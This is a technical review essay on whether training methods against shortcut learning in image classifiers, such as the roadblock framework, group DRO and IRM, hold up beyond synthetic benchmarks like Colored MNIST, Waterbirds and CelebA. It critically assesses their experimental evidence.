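# Whether shortcut-avoidance training works beyond the synthetic datasets it was tested on

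## What shortcuts are and how methods against them are tested

When an easy cue happens to match the labels in its training data, a neural network often learns to rely on that cue. This is called shortcut learning. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well on cow pictures by detecting grass, but then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to prevent this and have tested most of them on a small number of datasets, many of them built to test such methods. It is much less clear how far the gains carry over to ordinary data and large models.

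*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Most later work starts from this definition. A shortcut relies on a cue that matches the label in the training data and data like it, so it fails when the cue no longer matches the label.

### One example and two rules

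*Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with coloured shapes. Every training picture shows either a red circle or a green triangle. If the task is to name the shape, then shape is the core feature, the property that should decide the answer. Colour is a spurious feature because it matches the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

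The training pictures show red circles and green triangles, so two rules for identifying circles fit them perfectly: the outline is round, or the object is red. The test pictures show green circles and red triangles, and the colour rule gets every one wrong. Nothing in the training data shows that the colour rule is wrong, because the same pictures could be used just as well to teach colours.

An ordinary test set cannot show which rule a model has learned. Developers usually shuffle their data and hold part of it back for testing, which makes the test in-distribution, meaning its examples come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training examples. Here the test set would contain more red circles and green triangles, so both rules would score 100%, and collecting more of the same data would not change that. Only out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source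 or in different proportions, can distinguish the two rules.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the objects moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test with random sizes would expose a network that counted pixels, but not one that relied on position. Each out-of-distribution test rules out only the cues it varies.

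### Why the easier cue wins

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss on the training data, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. This objective does not favour the core feature. If the network can bring the loss close to zero using colour alone, further training does little to make it learn shape.

That explains why a network may learn nothing beyond colour, but not why it should learn colour first. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient by several of the same researchers, notes that location and shape are both valid solutions for the stars and moons, so the training setup gives no reason to expect one over the other. In practice, the network seems to learn whichever cue is easier. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each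 digit mostly appears in its own colour. Networks were trained on images where colour and digit agreed 99% of the time, and tested on images where the two were unrelated. With colour as the target, the network scored 99.97%. With the digit as the target, it scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for a network whose training images had no such correlation. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference.

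The order of learning fits this account. When the cue was the easier feature, the loss on examples that agree with it fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives two more reasons a network may rely on the cue. The core feature may be noisier than the cue, which makes the cue the better predictor within the training data. A very large network can also memorise the few exceptions one by one without learning what they have in common.

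Which rule is easier to learn depends on the model's architecture, loss and optimiser as well as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used position in the stars-and-moons task, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. One model may therefore learn a shortcut that another does not, which is one reason for caution about applying results from small networks to large ones.

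### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Most training sets are less extreme than the coloured shapes and contain some exceptions. Take 1,000 training pictures, 95% of which follow the pattern:

| Label | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 475 (bias-aligned) | 25 (bias-conflicting) |
| Triangle | 25 (bias-conflicting) | 475 (bias-aligned) |

Each cell is a group, meaning the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Nam and colleagues call an example bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. A blue circle is therefore bias-conflicting too, because a rule that looks for red misses it, even though blue points to neither label. For a finer division, "bias-conflicting" can be reserved for examples whose spurious feature points to a wrong label, and examples whose spurious feature points to no label can be called bias-neutral.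 *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) observes that, for the coloured digits, only the rule based on the digit itself classifies both the aligned and the conflicting examples correctly.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) based their evaluation on such a table in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They measured accuracy in each group and reported the lowest value, called worst-group accuracy, alongside the average.

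Now suppose a model uses only colour. On test data with the same proportions, it classifies 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, an average accuracy of 95%. It gets all the red circles and green triangles right and all the other pictures wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that always used shape correctly would score 100% on both measures, which is 5 points higher on average accuracy and 100 points higher on worst-group accuracy.

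Real networks can come close to the cue-only case. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background. After one pass over the training data, a standard image network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, average accuracy had risen by less than four points, to 97.3%, while worst-group accuracy had risen by more than fifty, to 60.0%.

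Comparing scores between papers requires care because papers report different kinds of accuracy. Many report "unbiased" accuracy, measured on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of class and cue. A model that uses only the cue scores 50% on such a test with two classes but 10% with ten digits and ten colours, so the network for which Nam and colleagues measured 50.34% had learned a good deal about digits. Other papers emphasise accuracy on bias-conflicting examples alone, which can make a method that overcorrects look better than it is. On Colored MNIST, *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) found that the method of Nam and colleagues was more accurate on bias-conflicting digits but much less accurate on bias-aligned ones. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this drop because it covers every group, but someone has to define the groups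 first.

### Three grades of test data

Test datasets differ in how much of the correlation between the cue and the label was created by the experimenter. In fully synthetic data, the experimenter adds the cue and sets exactly how strongly it correlates with the label. Colored MNIST is the standard example, with real handwritten digits and colour added by the experimenter.

Semi-synthetic data consist of real photographs combined or sampled to create a correlation. To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds, they could balance them in the test set and reliably measure accuracy on the rare groups. They note that they could not do this for their other datasets.

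In natural data, the spurious correlation is already present in the data as collected. One example is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, as used by Sagawa and colleagues. The task is to predict hair colour, the spurious feature is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Natural data are closest to actual use, but usually nobody has labelled all the cues in them, so the cause of a failure is harder to find.

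Other papers divide datasets differently from these grades. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates shortcuts found in existing datasets, decoys that someone added to simple datasets, and specialised datasets. It classes Waterbirds as specialised but attributes its correlation to the real world, since waterbirds do live near water, even though the pictures are pasted together. It also lists a version of CelebA that was resampled to strengthen the correlation in the training set and remove it from the test set, so the same photo collection can fall into two grades. The roughly 152,000 dog pictures in *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) are also hard to place in one grade, because they look like photographs but all came from an image generator.

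Niu and colleagues apply the label "real-world" to CelebA and to Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of people doing things like climbing. The photographs are real, but researchers created the shift between training and test data. Niu and colleagues kept CelebA's own proportions for training but sampled its test sets to balance or reverse the correlation. BAR's test set contains only scenes that conflict with those in training. Many other results labeled "real-world" are semi-synthetic in this sense, and the benchmarks have been slow to change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA.

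### What the methods change, and what they must know

It helps to sort the methods by the part of training they change. The methods differ a lot in what a user must know beforehand, even when they change the same part.

- Methods that change the weights of examples make the exceptions count for more. The simplest version evens out the groups and needs a group label for every training example. Nam and colleagues avoid labels by training an auxiliary biased model, a first network that they push towards the shortcut. An example's weight for the second network is the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses, so it is close to 1 where only the biased model fails. This needs neither group labels nor the identity of the cue, but it does assume that the cue is the easier thing to learn.
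- Methods that change the input remove, mask or scramble the cue, or paste objects onto new backgrounds. Most need to know what the cue is, often down to its position in each image. The roadblock framework of Niu and colleagues claims to need no such knowledge. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) goes the other way and adds a helpful feature to the input, for which the user must know roughly which parts of the input matter.
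- Methods that change the loss alter what training rewards. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group, max over *g* of the average loss in group *g*, where standard training minimises the overall average. It needs group labels for the training data. Other losses penalise the network for attending to the cue, and so need the cue's identity.
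- Methods that change the last layer keep the features that a network has already learned and refit only the step that turns them into an answer, typically on a smaller set with balanced groups. They need group labels for that set. The survey also describes a variant with several last layers, each trained against a different shortcut, which presupposes a list of shortcuts.
- Methods that change the number of solutions train several models to solve the task in different ways. They need neither group labels nor the cue to produce the models. Someone still has to choose among them or combine them, and a good choice takes some knowledge of the task. The roadblock framework belongs here too.

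Training with group labels can still fail. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss near zero in all groups and leaves group DRO with nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where group DRO and standard training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and standard training 25.0%.

Developers choose settings such as the length of training on a validation set, which is data held back for that purpose, and a method that trains without group labels may still use them there. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists separately whether each method it compares needs group labels for training and for validation, which is good practice. Waterbirds comes with a validation set that is more balanced than its training set. Sagawa and colleagues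 warn that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

### Three claims behind the word "works"

The most modest claim is that a method improves accuracy on a known cue. To support this, the experimenter names the cue, builds groups from it and shows that worst-group accuracy rises. Nearly all the tests described so far are of this kind, and they can establish the claim well for the dataset and model used.

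A stronger claim is that a method improves accuracy even when the data contain cues nobody planned for. Suppose the circles in the example are also slightly larger than the triangles, in every colour. If a method disables colour, the network could sort by size instead. Every group in the table would then score 100%, but the network would still fail on a small circle. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a general limit of current evaluation, which mostly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, although removing those can lead the model to use others. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from shifts that were not used to design or tune the method.

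The remaining claim is that a method makes the network learn different features. Accuracy alone cannot prove this, because last-layer methods leave the learned features unchanged and can improve worst-group accuracy only by using them differently. Niu and colleagues make this claim for their roadblocks, concluding in their abstract that the approach disables shortcuts and so learns "more robust features".

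## The roadblock method and its original experiments

Niu and colleagues found that penalising a network during training for having internal features similar to those of another network did not stop it from learning the same shortcut. The first network had learned to sort coloured digits by colour, and the second was meant to sort them by shape. They measured the distance between features in four ways, and each time the second network scored 100% on in-distribution digits and 0% on out-of-distribution ones, as a network using only colour would.

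They think this happens because a large network can represent the same information in many ways. Two networks can look very different inside while both rely on colour. So their roadblock framework instead tries to remove from the images whatever the first network relies on, then trains a new network on what is left.

### How the framework works

The framework has three parts. The blocked model is an ordinary trained network that does well on in-distribution data, and its weights stay frozen. The autoencoder alters the training images. The explorer model is a new network that learns the task from the altered images. Users don't have to specify the cue, because the blocked model's predictions determine what the autoencoder disrupts.

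Each of the three parts of the training has its own mean squared error (MSE) loss, which is the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. Here, *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered image and *n* is the number of classes.

- The reconstruction loss is MSE(*x*, *x′*). It keeps the altered image close to the original.
- The roadblock loss is MSE(blocked model's prediction on *x′*, [1/*n*, …, 1/*n*]). It reaches zero when the blocked model gives every class the same probability.
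- The accuracy loss is MSE(explorer's prediction on *x′*, correct label). It rewards the explorer for getting the altered image right.

Training alternates between updating the autoencoder, to reduce a weighted sum of the reconstruction and roadblock losses, and updating the explorer, to reduce the accuracy loss.

The two classes are circle and triangle. For a red circle from the earlier example, the blocked model relies on colour and predicts (1, 0), giving circle a probability of 1. The target is (0.5, 0.5), so the roadblock loss is 0.25. If the autoencoder paints the circle grey and the blocked model's prediction changes to (0.5, 0.5), the loss falls to zero. The outline is still there, so the explorer can learn from it.

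This resembles adversarial training, in which developers make small changes to the inputs that cause a network to answer wrongly, and then train it on the changed inputs. An adversarial example, however, only has to produce a wrong answer. Painting the red circle green would do that, because the blocked model would now predict a triangle, but it would not reduce the loss under the uniform target. A prediction of (0, 1) is as far from (0.5, 0.5) as the original was, so the loss stays at 0.25.

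The choice of target affects what the explorer can learn. If the autoencoder turned every circle green and every triangle red, colour would still predict the label perfectly, and the explorer could learn the reversed colour rule. Grey shapes prevent this because their colour doesn't predict the label. Niu and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on coloured digits, and it scored slightly below standard training for every share of exceptions.

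One weakness is that the autoencoder's objective contains no term for the explorer's success. Only the reconstruction loss protects the core feature, the shape of a digit, and it penalises all pixel changes equally, whether they affect colour or shape. If this loss has too much weight relative to the rest of the objective, the autoencoder returns the image almost unchanged and the explorer still learns the shortcut, but if it has too little, the explorer struggles to learn anything. The autoencoder's size matters in a similar way, since out-of-distribution accuracy first rose and then fell as the researchers enlarged its narrowest layer.

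The framework also works best when the blocked model relies almost entirely on the shortcut. If the model has also learned something about shape, it will stay partly confident until the autoencoder damages the shape too.

### Repeating the process and combining the models

A trained explorer can become a blocked model too. The roadblock loss then averages over all the blocked models, and the autoencoder has to confuse all of them while a new explorer learns another way to do the task. Niu and colleagues stop when a new explorer no longer does well on the training set, which they take as a sign that few useful features remain. The explorer may also fail because the autoencoder, in confusing several models at once, has damaged the image too badly for any model to learn from it. This ambiguity rarely comes up in practice, because they found two models sufficient in most cases and usually stopped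 there.

The method produces a set of models that do the same task in different ways, and the user has to decide how to use them. It disables the shortcut only temporarily, because the researchers think an easy feature may still be useful. So when nothing is known about the test conditions, they recommend fusing the features of all the models. Another option is to let the models vote, in which case strong disagreement can flag an input as out-of-distribution.

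A user who knows enough about the task can pick one model. If the aim is to ignore a biased cue, the suggested choice is the model with the higher training accuracy. This only helps if the cue fails somewhere in the training data.

### Results on coloured digits

On Colored MNIST, Niu and colleagues compared roadblocks with standard training and several rival methods at four shares of exceptions. The rivals include the reweighting method of Nam and colleagues and LDD, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*. Neither gets any information about the cue. ReBias does, in effect, because its design assumes a cue, such as colour or texture, that a network can read from small patches of the image.

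| Exceptions in training data | Standard training | Nam and colleagues | LDD | Roadblocks | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.19% | 52.50% | 65.22% | 66.64% | 70.47% |
| 1% | 52.09% | 61.89% | 81.73% | 82.04% | 87.40% |
| 2% | 65.86% | 71.03% | 84.79% | 84.93% | 92.91% |
| 5% | 82.17% | 80.57% | 89.66% | 88.65% | 96.96% |

Roadblocks improve on standard training when exceptions are rare, by 31 points at 0.5%. Their advantage over LDD is much less clear, since the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other in every row and LDD is ahead at 5%. At 0.5%, the standard deviations across runs are 2.15 points for roadblocks and 4.41 for LDD, so the 1.42-point gap could easily be noise.

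ReBias has the highest score in every row, about 4 to 8 points above roadblocks. However, giving a method information about the cue does not guarantee a good result. EnD receives the colour label of every training image, but it scored 34.28% at 0.5%, slightly worse than standard training.

Roadblocks and LDD both let the network learn from the shapes of the many ordinary digits without colour giving away the answer, which may explain their similar scores. LDD trains two encoders, one for the core features and one for the cue, and then swaps the cue features between images, so that the shape of one digit appears with the colour features of another. Roadblocks repaint the digits themselves.

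An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why this helps. They compared two ways of training on coloured digits. In one, exceptions made up half of every batch but came from a training set with only 1% exceptions. In the other, exceptions made up only 1% of each batch but came from a set with 5%. The first scored 67.19% and the second 77.97%, so seeing a greater variety of exceptions helped more than seeing the same few repeatedly. At a share of 0.5%, the training set contains only 249 exceptions, and showing them to the network more often does not make them more varied.

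The gain from roadblocks shrinks to 6.5 points when 5% of the training digits are exceptions. Standard training already scores 82.17% in that setting, so there is less room to improve. The blocked model has presumably also learned a good deal about shape from the exceptions, so the autoencoder would have to disturb the shape to confuse it. That could be part of why LDD scores slightly higher, although no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

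### Results on photographs

Niu and colleagues tested the method on photographs from the CelebA and BAR datasets as well as on synthetic data.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise heavy make-up, with gender as the spurious feature. Standard training scored 33.75% on bias-conflicting portraits, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network was mostly following gender. Roadblocks raised the score to 64.06%, about 10 points above the next best method, but the network still got more than a third of these portraits wrong.

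The other CelebA test makes overcorrection unlikely. On a test set balanced across gender and make-up, accuracy rose from 62.00% with standard training to 79.73% with roadblocks. If conflicting portraits make up half of that set, accuracy on the bias-aligned half must have been about 90% for standard training and 95% for roadblocks. The same calculation gives about 82% for LDD, which seems to have achieved some of its gains on the conflicting portraits by losing accuracy on the bias-aligned ones.

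On BAR, where the network has to identify which of six actions is shown against an unfamiliar background, it scored 49.91% with standard training, 63.50% with LDD and 69.51% with roadblocks.

*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) points out that BAR's original training set contains no bias-conflicting examples. This makes BAR harder than the digits in one respect, because a method that gives more weight to such examples has none to use. Roadblocks do not need them to train the explorer, so the framework should have an advantage here, and the scores are consistent with that.

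The researchers also ran two smaller tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ten ordinary ImageNet classes, average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 96.0%. If they used ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, the difference is 17 pictures out of 500. On ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures. Accuracy rose from 66.32% to 70.21% with backgrounds from random classes, and from 62.59% to 67.73% with backgrounds from the next class in the list. It barely changed on the unaltered pictures. Even if these gains of about 4 and 5 points hold up, they are far smaller than the gains of 20 and 30 points on BAR and on CelebA's bias-conflicting portraits.

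### What the autoencoder does to a photograph

On the digits, the framework works roughly as described. The autoencoder recolours the digits consistently and leaves their shapes readable, so one can see in the altered images that the original colour is gone.

Niu and colleagues say that changes like the repainting are hard to achieve in photographs and that the autoencoder mainly adds noise to them. On CelebA it blurs the face, mostly around the contour, while on BAR it mostly blurs the surroundings. The changes are subtle enough that the published difference images show them at five times their actual strength.

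Adding noise or blur to training images is a common way to make a network more robust in general, and it can raise accuracy without disabling any particular shortcut. This weakens the link between the accuracy gain and the proposed explanation. The paper does not report a comparison with a network trained on images with the same amount of noise or blur, applied without regard to the blocked model. If such a network did just as well, the roadblock would not be responsible for the gain.

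A more basic problem is that the autoencoder might lower the roadblock loss by exploiting quirks of the blocked model. Adversarial examples show that a change too small for a person to notice can make a particular network misclassify an image. The gender of the person in the portrait would still be visible, and the explorer could use it. If anything, the reconstruction loss makes this more likely, because it favours small changes.

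The researchers offer two more kinds of evidence for the claim that the explorer uses different features. One is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that matter most for a prediction. On a picture of a mountain climber, the standard network's heat map centres on the mountain and the explorer's on the climber. The researchers selected the BAR examples in the main comparison as representative, but drew the CelebA examples at random.

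The other is SVCCA, a method for measuring how similar the layers of two networks are. On the digits, the explorer had little in common with a standard network outside a few of the lower layers. On BAR, some of the corresponding layers remained similar, which the researchers think may reflect complex features that both networks need. They left out CelebA, the photographs on which roadblocks gained most, because the analysis was too large to compute.

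### How much weight the results can bear

All the main comparisons are weaker because Niu and colleagues copied most of the rival scores, including those for standard training, from earlier papers. The 35.19% on the digits comes from Lee and colleagues, so the 31-point gain compares networks trained by two different teams. Small differences in data preparation or training length would be counted in the gain. The images may also have differed, since Niu's team attribute their version of the coloured digits to Lee's team in one place and to Nam's in another.

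The paper also credits the rival results on BAR to Lee and colleagues, but the main results of that work cover coloured digits, small photographs with added corruptions, and a set of faces, not BAR, so the source of these scores is unclear. For CelebA, the scores for standard training, EnD and the method of Nam and colleagues come from the EnD paper. The ReBias and LDD scores have no credited source, so the researchers probably ran those methods themselves.

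Accuracy also depends heavily on the loss weights. On BAR, the researchers tried 25 combinations of the roadblock and reconstruction weights and kept the best. Test accuracy ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%, and two combinations did worse than the copied baseline of 49.91%. The reported score is 69.51%, so it looks as though they chose the weights on the test set, which tends to make a result too optimistic. A user with a new dataset would normally have no out-of-distribution test set for choosing the weights.

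The networks were small even for their time. A simple network with three hidden layers classified the digits, and ResNet-18, a compact convolutional network, classified the photographs. For CelebA and BAR, ResNet-18 started from weights already trained on ImageNet. This is common for BAR because its training set is so small, and *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) also uses a pretrained network there. The explorer therefore began with a wide range of visual features on those two datasets, and these results don't show how much of the improvement depends on those features.

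All of the tasks are image classification with at most ten classes. None involves text, a large model or data from a deployed system. A limited search by title found no independent replication of the roadblock framework and no use of it at a larger scale. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a replication could appear inside a paper about something else, but so far the positive results come from the original team's experiments.

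### Removing small cues with a lens

The method most similar to roadblocks is in *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), which puts a "lens" made of two image-processing networks in front of the classifier. One network produces a mask *A* that marks where the suspected shortcut is, and the other produces a replacement *R*. The classifier then receives *A* · *R* + (1 − *A*) · *x*, which is the replacement where the mask is on and the original image *x* elsewhere.

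The lens and the classifier train together, with the classifier adjusting to reduce its error and the lens adjusting to increase it. To stop the lens from erasing everything, a penalty applies once the mask covers more than a set share of the image, ρ. The researchers noticed that training could cycle. The lens removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, and the lens then stopped removing it. They fixed this by also giving the classifier the unaltered image, so that it kept using the cue and the lens kept removing it.

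They tested the lens on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding a dot whose colour revealed the class. For networks trained on these images, the lens raised accuracy on clean test images from 28.5% to 70.5%, close to the 75.1% of a network trained without the dots. When the dot's position revealed the class instead, the lens raised accuracy from 41.9% to 69.0%.

On grey pictures of geese and pelicans from ImageNet, the cue was either a logo or a text watermark across the whole picture. The lens raised accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1% for the logo, but only from 52.4% to 61.0% for the watermark. With two classes, accuracy without the lens was close to chance in both cases.

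The difference between the logo and the watermark fits the method's main assumption that shortcuts are small and local while true features spread over more of the image. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that cues such as backgrounds or lighting do not fit this assumption. The method also needs a good value for ρ. On CIFAR-10, the best value was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covered, but someone who does not know the cue could not use its size to choose ρ.

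They also applied the lens to chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia, where text and markers in the corners may reveal the diagnosis. They had no test images without these suspected cues on which to measure accuracy, so they relied on Grad-CAM heat maps, which moved from the corners towards the lungs.

### Changing the features instead of the image

A year before the roadblock experiments, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, tried to avoid the same problem with photographs. They considered it very hard to change the meaning of an image by editing its pixels, so they altered the network's internal representation of the image instead, a method they call implicit feature modification.

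Their work concerns contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to turn each unlabelled image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of two versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The encoder can succeed by using colour alone if that is enough to tell the images apart. The researchers proved, under idealised assumptions about the data, that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it captures a given feature or ignores it completely, so better optimisation cannot solve the problem.

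They then trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which colour, shape and texture vary independently. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the images harder to tell apart led encoders to represent shape and texture better but colour worse. Neither setting produced an encoder that represented all three well.

Implicit feature modification is designed to avoid this trade-off. For a given image, it shifts the embedding of the matching image away from it and the embeddings of the other images closer, each by at most a fixed distance. This weakens whichever features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. A simple formula gives the best shift, so the method adds no computational overhead. The encoder then trains on the average of the original loss and the loss after the shift, so it can keep the easy feature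 while learning others. The roadblock method has a similar goal but combines a blocked model with an explorer, while implicit feature modification uses a single network.

Robinson and colleagues report better performance on vision and medical imaging tasks. According to MIT News' *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence*, the tests included pictures of vehicles and medical images of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the encoder improved on all the features they evaluated. That supports the claim that the encoder captures more of what is in the image. But a classifier built on it might still rely on a misleading cue, because the cue remains among the features it can use.

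### Giving less weight to easy examples

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) change how much each training example counts, without altering the images or features. They reason that a hard problem rarely has a trivial solution, so an image that a very simple network can classify probably contains a shortcut. They first train a network with a single small convolutional layer, then weight each image by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that this network assigns to the correct label. Images that the small network classifies correctly with high confidence therefore count for almost nothing when the large network is trained.

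The researchers tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 30% of the training images they planted a cue, either a line of three red or blue pixels in the corner or a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. After standard training, the large network did very well when the cue matched the class and poorly when they swapped the cues. With the weights, its accuracy was similarly high for matching cues, swapped cues and no cues.

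The first network had to be simple. Weights from the small network predicted with 91.53% accuracy whether an image contained the corner line. Weights from a full-size network reached 70.02%, no better than always answering "no cue", since 70% of the images had none. But even a small network can be too capable for an easy task. The weights helped less for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network had learned real features of both. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees the right size.

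Müller and colleagues also object that the approach may fail when a large share of the images contain the shortcut. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 70% of the images lacked the planted shortcut, and the large network could learn what it needed from those. In Colored MNIST, all but 0.5% of the digits carry the shortcut, so discounting those that do would leave very little to learn from. Roadblocks are meant to keep the useful part of such images, which is an advantage.

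### Adding a better shortcut

Priming, the method of *Fighting Fire with Fire*, leaves the misleading cue in place and gives the network an easier and more reliable one. A first network makes a rough prediction from the part of the input that a person considers important. The main network then receives this prediction along with the full input. This is meant to make the main network build on the prediction instead of the misleading cue.

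The researchers tested priming on NICO, a set of animal photographs sorted by context, such as on grass or at home. Each animal appeared in seven contexts in the training set and in all ten in the test set. For the important part of each image, they used an automatic crop around the most prominent object. Accuracy rose from 42.61% with standard training to 49.00% with priming. But a network given only the crop already scored 47.54%, so most of the gain seems to come from locating the main object.

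The other tests used simulators and involved a different kind of shortcut. A network that learns to drive by imitating an expert can do well in training by repeating its last action, because an expert's actions usually change little from one moment to the next. A car driven this way may stop at a red light and never start again. In these tests, the researchers used the latest video frame as the important part of the input. With priming, the share of routes completed in dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator rose from 34.1% to 49.3%, and timeouts fell from 36.1 to 12.0 per 100 routes. The latest frame was not enough on its own, since a network that saw nothing else completed only 13.1% of routes. Priming also raised scores on three simulated robot control tasks. The researchers warn that a poor choice of important inputs can make performance worse.

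The NICO experiment also tested ReBias, a leading method on the coloured digits, on more natural photographs. ReBias beat standard training by 35 points on the digits when 0.5% of them were exceptions, but by only 2.6 points on NICO, where it scored 45.23%. The size of its gain on the digits was a poor guide to its gain on the photographs, although the two tests differ in many ways. For example, NICO varies the whole setting of a picture, while the digits vary only colour.

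## What theory says a method must assume

Every method against shortcuts needs either an assumption about the shortcut or some extra information, because training data alone don't show which of two cues is the shortcut. Most methods rely on an assumption, for example that the shortcut covers a small part of the image or that a very simple network can learn it. Niu and colleagues present roadblocks as free of such assumptions, but the same requirement applies to them.

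### Why the training data cannot settle it

In the earlier example of red circles and green triangles, the colour rule and the shape rule give the same prediction for every training picture, so any loss that compares predictions with labels is equal for both. Giving some pictures more weight changes both losses by the same amount. A penalty on complicated rules would favour the simpler rule, but nothing in the pictures shows that the simpler rule is the right one.

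Exceptions to the cue can help a method tell the core feature from the cue, but only if the core feature matches the labels better than the cue does. If a few of the circles are green, for example, the colour rule gets them wrong and the shape rule doesn't.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST in which colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data but worse in the test data. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the resulting label for 80% of the digits in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. Each part has 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so colour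 predicts the training label 85% of the time overall. In the test data it does so only 10% of the time. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while a network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test data.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turned this dataset around. In their version, called MCOLOR, colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape is the spurious feature. It matches the label for 80% of the digits in one part of the training data and 70% in the other, then for 10% at test. Once someone pools the two parts, both datasets contain the same mixture:

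| | Colour matches label | Colour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not | 21.25% | 3.75% |

A method trained only on the pooled images and labels can't distinguish the two datasets, so it will learn the same rule from both. A rule that does well on one test set will do badly on the other. More data would not help, because the two mixtures would still be identical.

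Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whenever the data mix several environments and the spurious features are related to the label, some other process with different core features could have produced the same data. Methods that use only inputs and labels can still succeed in practice, but their success then depends on an additional assumption, which Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state openly.

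### Information that breaks the tie

One kind of extra information is a record of where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues call each source, such as a hospital, a country or a year, an environment. In their dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and label differs between the two training environments, while the link between shape and label is the same in both.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises the sum over environments *e* of

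R*ₑ*(Φ) + λ · (slope of R*ₑ*(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)²,

where Φ is the model's output, R*ₑ* is its average loss in environment *e* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A model that uses only colour should be about 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single scale suits both and it pays a penalty. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both, so it can avoid the penalty. IRM scored 66.9% on the test digits, not far below the network that saw only grey ones.

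IRM has limits even when the environments are known. If colour had matched 85% of the labels in both environments, it would have looked as stable as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantees for linear models, and these guarantees require more environments as the number of features grows, although two were enough in the digit experiment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version can fail on coloured digits, most visibly when colour is the core feature.

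Developers often throw away information about where their data came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions. The people who prepared the standard dataset shuffled these digits together, hiding which patterns hold across writers.

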